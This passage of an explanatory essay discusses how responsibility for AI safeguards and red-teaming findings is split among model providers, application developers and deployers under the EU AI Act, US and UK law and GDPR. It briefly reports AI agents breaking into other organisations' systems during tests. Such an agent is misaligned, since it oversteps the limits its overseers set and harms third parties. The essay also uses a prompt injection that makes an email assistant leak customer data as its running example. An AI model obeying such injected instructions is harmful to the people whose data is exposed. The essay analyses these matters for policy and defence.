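The argument for making the provider responsible for safeguards is that it knows the model best and its fixes can reach every product at once. It has the training data, the activations and the results of its own red teaming. Most application developers have none of these, and many are too small to employ a security specialist. If the provider leaves a weakness in place, thousands of companies have to find and repair it separately, and the least careful ones will fail to do so.

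One argument for making the application developer responsible for safeguards is that the danger depends on what the product does. The provider does not know whether an email assistant can send messages to strangers, or whether a budget figure is confidential. If it tried to prevent every misuse in the model, it would block doctors, novelists and security analysts along with attackers, and a single bad decision would affect every product. The developer also chose to add the sending tool and profits from it, so it seems fair to expect her to make it safe.

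Each argument can become an excuse. A provider can blame a weakness on how the model is used because it does not want to pay for the repair, and a developer can blame the model for a leak that one line of code would have stopped.

The disagreement is easier to settle one finding at a time, by asking whether someone could recognise the harm without knowing anything about the product. Detailed help with a chemical weapon is dangerous in any application, so the provider should do most of the work to prevent it, with the platform's filters as a backup. Forwarding a budget figure can be harmless or disastrous depending on who asked for it and who receives it, which only the developer and the deployer can know. The MCP flaw falls between the two. Starting a program is normal, but hardly any product should let a stranger choose which one, so the kits should have blocked that by default and let developers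 make exceptions.

Companies will still disagree about some findings, and attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. Someone who finds a flaw in the path between a model and a tool should report it to every company that could reduce the harm, tell each of them who else has the report, and ask them to name one owner. Until they do, the email assistant's developer should assume that nobody else will fix the flaw, and should switch off the affected tool.

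## What the law requires of each party

The law requires some of this work, mostly from the companies that train the largest models. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those on models since 2 August 2026. The Act requires little of the developer of an ordinary email assistant, for whom older laws on data protection and negligence matter more.

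### Providers and deployers

The Act treats models and systems separately. The European Commission says in its published answers to companies' questions that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. An "AI system" is therefore roughly the application layer.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

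The company that trained the model and the developer who sells the email assistant are therefore both providers. The company whose staff use it is the deployer. If that company built its own assistant, it would be both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The Act also binds companies outside the EU if they sell in the EU or people there use their system's output.

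These definitions don't include a separate role for platforms. A platform may be a provider, a supplier of components to a provider, or both. The think tank CERRE notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

The table shows the duties most relevant to red teaming. "High-risk" systems are those with uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as some uses in employment and law enforcement, and those built into certain regulated products.

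| Party | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Document the model's testing, and inform companies that build on it | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | As above |
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure that users know they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
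| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep logs, and design for human oversight, robustness and security | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Supervise and monitor it, keep logs and report incidents | As for providers of high-risk systems |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, pushed back the dates when the rules for high-risk AI systems take effect. Many older guides still give the earlier date of August 2026.

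An assistant that summarises and sends office email is probably not high-risk. If it isn't, the Act applies only its transparency rules and list of banned practices, and does not require the developer to red-team her product. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that the law would place no duties on 85% of AI systems.

### What model providers must test and disclose

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but generally cannot escape the classification by adding safeguards. This seems right, since someone can switch off or bypass a filter.

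These providers must conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty applies to the model, so it does not cover the email assistant's permissions or its approval screen. It also covers only systemic risks. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines these as risks that are specific to the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale along the supply chain. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions easily fits that definition, and a weakness that exposed every assistant built on the same model might, but a leak of one company's budget figure does not.

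A new release can legally count as an existing model, because the Commission treats every version that a company develops from one large training run as the same model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a version of one of them released under a new name in late 2026 could still be within the grace period. Outsiders may be unable to tell, because this can depend on unpublished details of the training.

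The European Commission's *Article 53* requires documentation that gives companies building on a model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to trade secret protection. The email assistant's developer could reasonably expect to learn that the model sometimes obeys instructions in documents, but she probably could not demand to see the attacks that revealed this.

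If she thinks the provider has withheld information it owes her, she can complain to the Commission through a channel described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The complaints tool open to the public does not cover breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

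### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply. A provider that does not follow it must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

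That chapter applies to models with systemic risk and is much more specific than the Act. Signatories should have safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, for example by filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. They should also monitor models after release and give independent evaluators access to them. If a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, signatories should send a first report within two days. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days.

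The difference between the Code and the Act could matter in a dispute. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing and to monitor models on the market. Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing and the reduction of risks from a model's use, but it does not mention outside experts, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

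### When a change makes someone a provider

A company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. If the email assistant's developer retrained an open model on a few thousand hostile emails, she would use a tiny fraction of that.

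The test works less well for changes that make a model more dangerous. Someone can remove a model's refusals with little computing power, far below the threshold. The Commission calls the threshold only "indicative", so it could still treat that person as a provider on the ground that the systemic risk had changed. It also says its approach may change as the technology and market develop.

High-risk systems have a separate rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up the email assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and takes on a provider's duties.

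Under the July 2026 amendments, the original provider in such a case must give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is the closest the Act comes to making one company share its red-team findings with another. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and most developers will probably include that in their terms.

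The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so this rule would probably not have helped developers who inherited the MCP flaw from the open-source kits.

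### What deployers must do

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. An employer must tell affected workers before using such a system at work. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use poses a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, before anyone else.

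Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Doing so would have preserved the whole record of the three-week API key theft. But the rule covers only logs the deployer controls, and a company that rents an assistant may control very few of them. That company should agree in the contract on who keeps the rest.

None of this applies to a company that uses the email assistant for ordinary correspondence. An employer that only buys staff licences for a model already on the EU market also does not have to check that the model complies.

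### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems whose maker also built the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, so an independent developer's email assistant and a model company's own assistant could have different regulators.

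The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

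On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about changes to the companies' safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

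Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a decision that any company had broken the rules on models.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies have a serious argument that it doesn't, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests.

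But the exclusion may not cover every incident. It does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, though a company could reply that it never meant to test on real targets. It also covers only models not yet on the market. Since the Commission treats versions from one training run as a single model, it could argue that a test version of a released model was already on the market. Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if a product sold to others depends on it. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

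Uuk also describes an open letter from three campaign groups and several researchers and politicians, who complain that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. The criticism is fair, because a duty to document adversarial testing is of limited use if nobody outside the company can judge whether the testing was any good.

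### US state laws and voluntary standards

American states have also focused on the companies that train the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

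Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

These laws require almost nothing of the email assistant's developer, because she does not train a frontier model. California's law defines critical incidents mainly as those involving deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks or loss of control, so it would not require even the model's provider to report an ordinary leak of customer data.

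The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and its companion document on generative AI are voluntary. They can still acquire some legal force if a customer writes them into a contract or a court looks to them when deciding what a careful company would have done. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to test or repair anything.

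### Online services in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on the services that users see. Social media platforms, search engines and similar services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content or content harmful to children, including through any generative AI features within the Act's scope. They must also take proportionate steps to reduce these risks.

The Act does not specify red teaming as the method. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, recommends ten good practices in its discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), which is not formal guidance. They include defining the harm before testing, choosing measures for the results, and being prepared to cancel a release if the weaknesses are too serious. Ofcom said it might later add red teaming to its formal codes.

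Ofcom expects application developers to do some testing themselves, especially when the model's maker does not share its full results. For example, a social network for teenagers should test its chatbot for content about eating disorders even if the model has passed general safety tests. Experts also told Ofcom that some companies are so eager to launch that they do not fix the problems that testing finds.

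Cost is one reason for Ofcom's caution. OpenAI reportedly paid 50 experts about $100 an hour to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, or between $50,000 and $200,000 in total. A large platform could easily afford that but a small one could not, and Ofcom asked for advice on how smaller services should test. In 2024, companies also could not directly test whether a model would produce child sexual abuse material, because creating it was a crime under UK law.

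The email assistant is probably outside this regime, because the Act exempts services that only carry email.

### Who answers for a chatbot in court

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that claim, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

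Under the tribunal's ruling, a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or comes from a chatbot. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether the software's supplier should share the cost.

Two American cases concern whether AI suppliers can be held liable, but the courts ruled only that the claims could proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California held in 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a mother could pursue claims over her son's suicide, including the claim that the chatbot app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

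In all three cases, the complaint was about how the product treated its own user. A prompt injection sent by email also involves a criminal outsider, and a company may try to put all the blame on him.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a theft does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate. The organisation cannot escape liability just because a third party caused the damage.

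### A leak of customer data

Suppose a European retailer uses the email assistant, and an email containing injected instructions makes the assistant send 3,000 customers' names and addresses to a stranger. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats this as a personal data breach. The retailer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the application developer is a processor, which handles the data for the retailer.

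| Party | What it may have to report | What it would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The breach, to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk; to the customers as well if the risk is high | That it chose a suitable supplier, limited the assistant's access and acted promptly |
| Application developer | The breach, to the retailer without undue delay | That permissions, approval screens, tests and logs were appropriate to the risk |
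| Platform | The breach, to the company it works for without undue delay, if it handles the data | Which filters were on, and what they flagged |
| Model provider | A serious incident, to the AI Office, if the model poses systemic risk; if it also hosts the model, it may have a processor's duties too | What adversarial testing it did, and which limitations it disclosed |

If the developer's detection rule raises an alert on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the companies could disagree about when anyone became aware of the breach, and so about when the 72 hours began. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, and a raw alert may not provide that certainty. But a company that leaves alerts unread all weekend will have trouble showing that its security was appropriate.

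Customers can claim compensation from the retailer or, if it failed in its own duties, from a processor. Either can escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. In such a claim, the developer's red-team records would help her if they show that she found this type of attack, restricted the sending tool and retested it, but they are probably the best evidence against her if they show that she found it in March and postponed the repair until autumn. She should keep them anyway, since without them she could hardly prove that her security was appropriate.

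Nobody has settled what counts as appropriate security against prompt injection. A developer who relied on a filter alone would be in a weak position, because adaptive attacks have often beaten published filters. A developer who also used narrow permissions and an approval screen could make a much better case, but a court might still ask why the assistant had access to the whole customer list.

The model provider is the hardest party to hold liable. If it only supplied the model and never handled the emails, it may be neither a controller nor a processor. The AI Act allows for fines and orders but gives the customers no compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers data loss only when data is destroyed or corrupted, and the stranger has only obtained a copy. The retailer and the developer may be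 able to recover some of their costs from the provider under their contracts, unless those contracts exclude it.

It is also unclear whether the leak is a "serious incident" under the AI Act. The definition includes any malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. Read literally, this could cover a single misdirected customer list, although the other outcomes in the definition are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until the Commission or a court clarifies the definition, a model provider that learns of the leak would be wise to report it if the same attack works on other products.
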